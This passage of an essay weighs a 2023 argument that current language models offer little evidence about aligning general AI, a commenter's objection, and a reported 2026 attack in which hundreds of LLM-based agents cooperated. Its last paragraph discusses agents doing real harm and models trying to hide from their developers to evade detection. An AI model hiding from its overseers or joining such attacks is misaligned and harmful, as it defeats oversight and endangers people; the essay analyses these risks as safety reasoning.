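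*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from 2023, argues more broadly that language models were safe because they lacked the general ability to plan and pursue goals, which also limited their usefulness. It predicts that developers who want more useful systems will eventually remove this limit through an apparently minor design change. They will still believe their systems are safe, without noticing that the reason for that belief no longer applies.

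A commenter on the essay objected that AI systems no smarter than people, but cheap and 100 times as fast, could already have enormous effects. The commenter also thought careful experiments on current models could provide significant evidence about later ones, and called the conclusion overstated. The author conceded that the title may have gone too far but mostly stood by the argument.

The events of 2026 fit the warning better than the reassurance. The essay predicted that developers could enlarge language models 1,000-fold under the existing training setup without making them agents in a dangerous sense. Three years later, hundreds of agents built on language models cooperated in an attack. By then, training also included much more reinforcement learning on long tasks, so the prediction may have been right about the models of 2023 but no use as a guide to later ones.

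Evidence that agents are dangerous is likely to stay valid longer than evidence that they are safe. The July attack showed that agents can do real harm even if they learn nothing lasting from experience, and a better learning method is unlikely to make them less capable of it. But if a model with fixed weights fails to hide from its developers for a month, that is weak evidence that a successor would fail too if it could remember why it was caught. Developers may also have less time to repeat the tests if automated researchers invent the better learning method.
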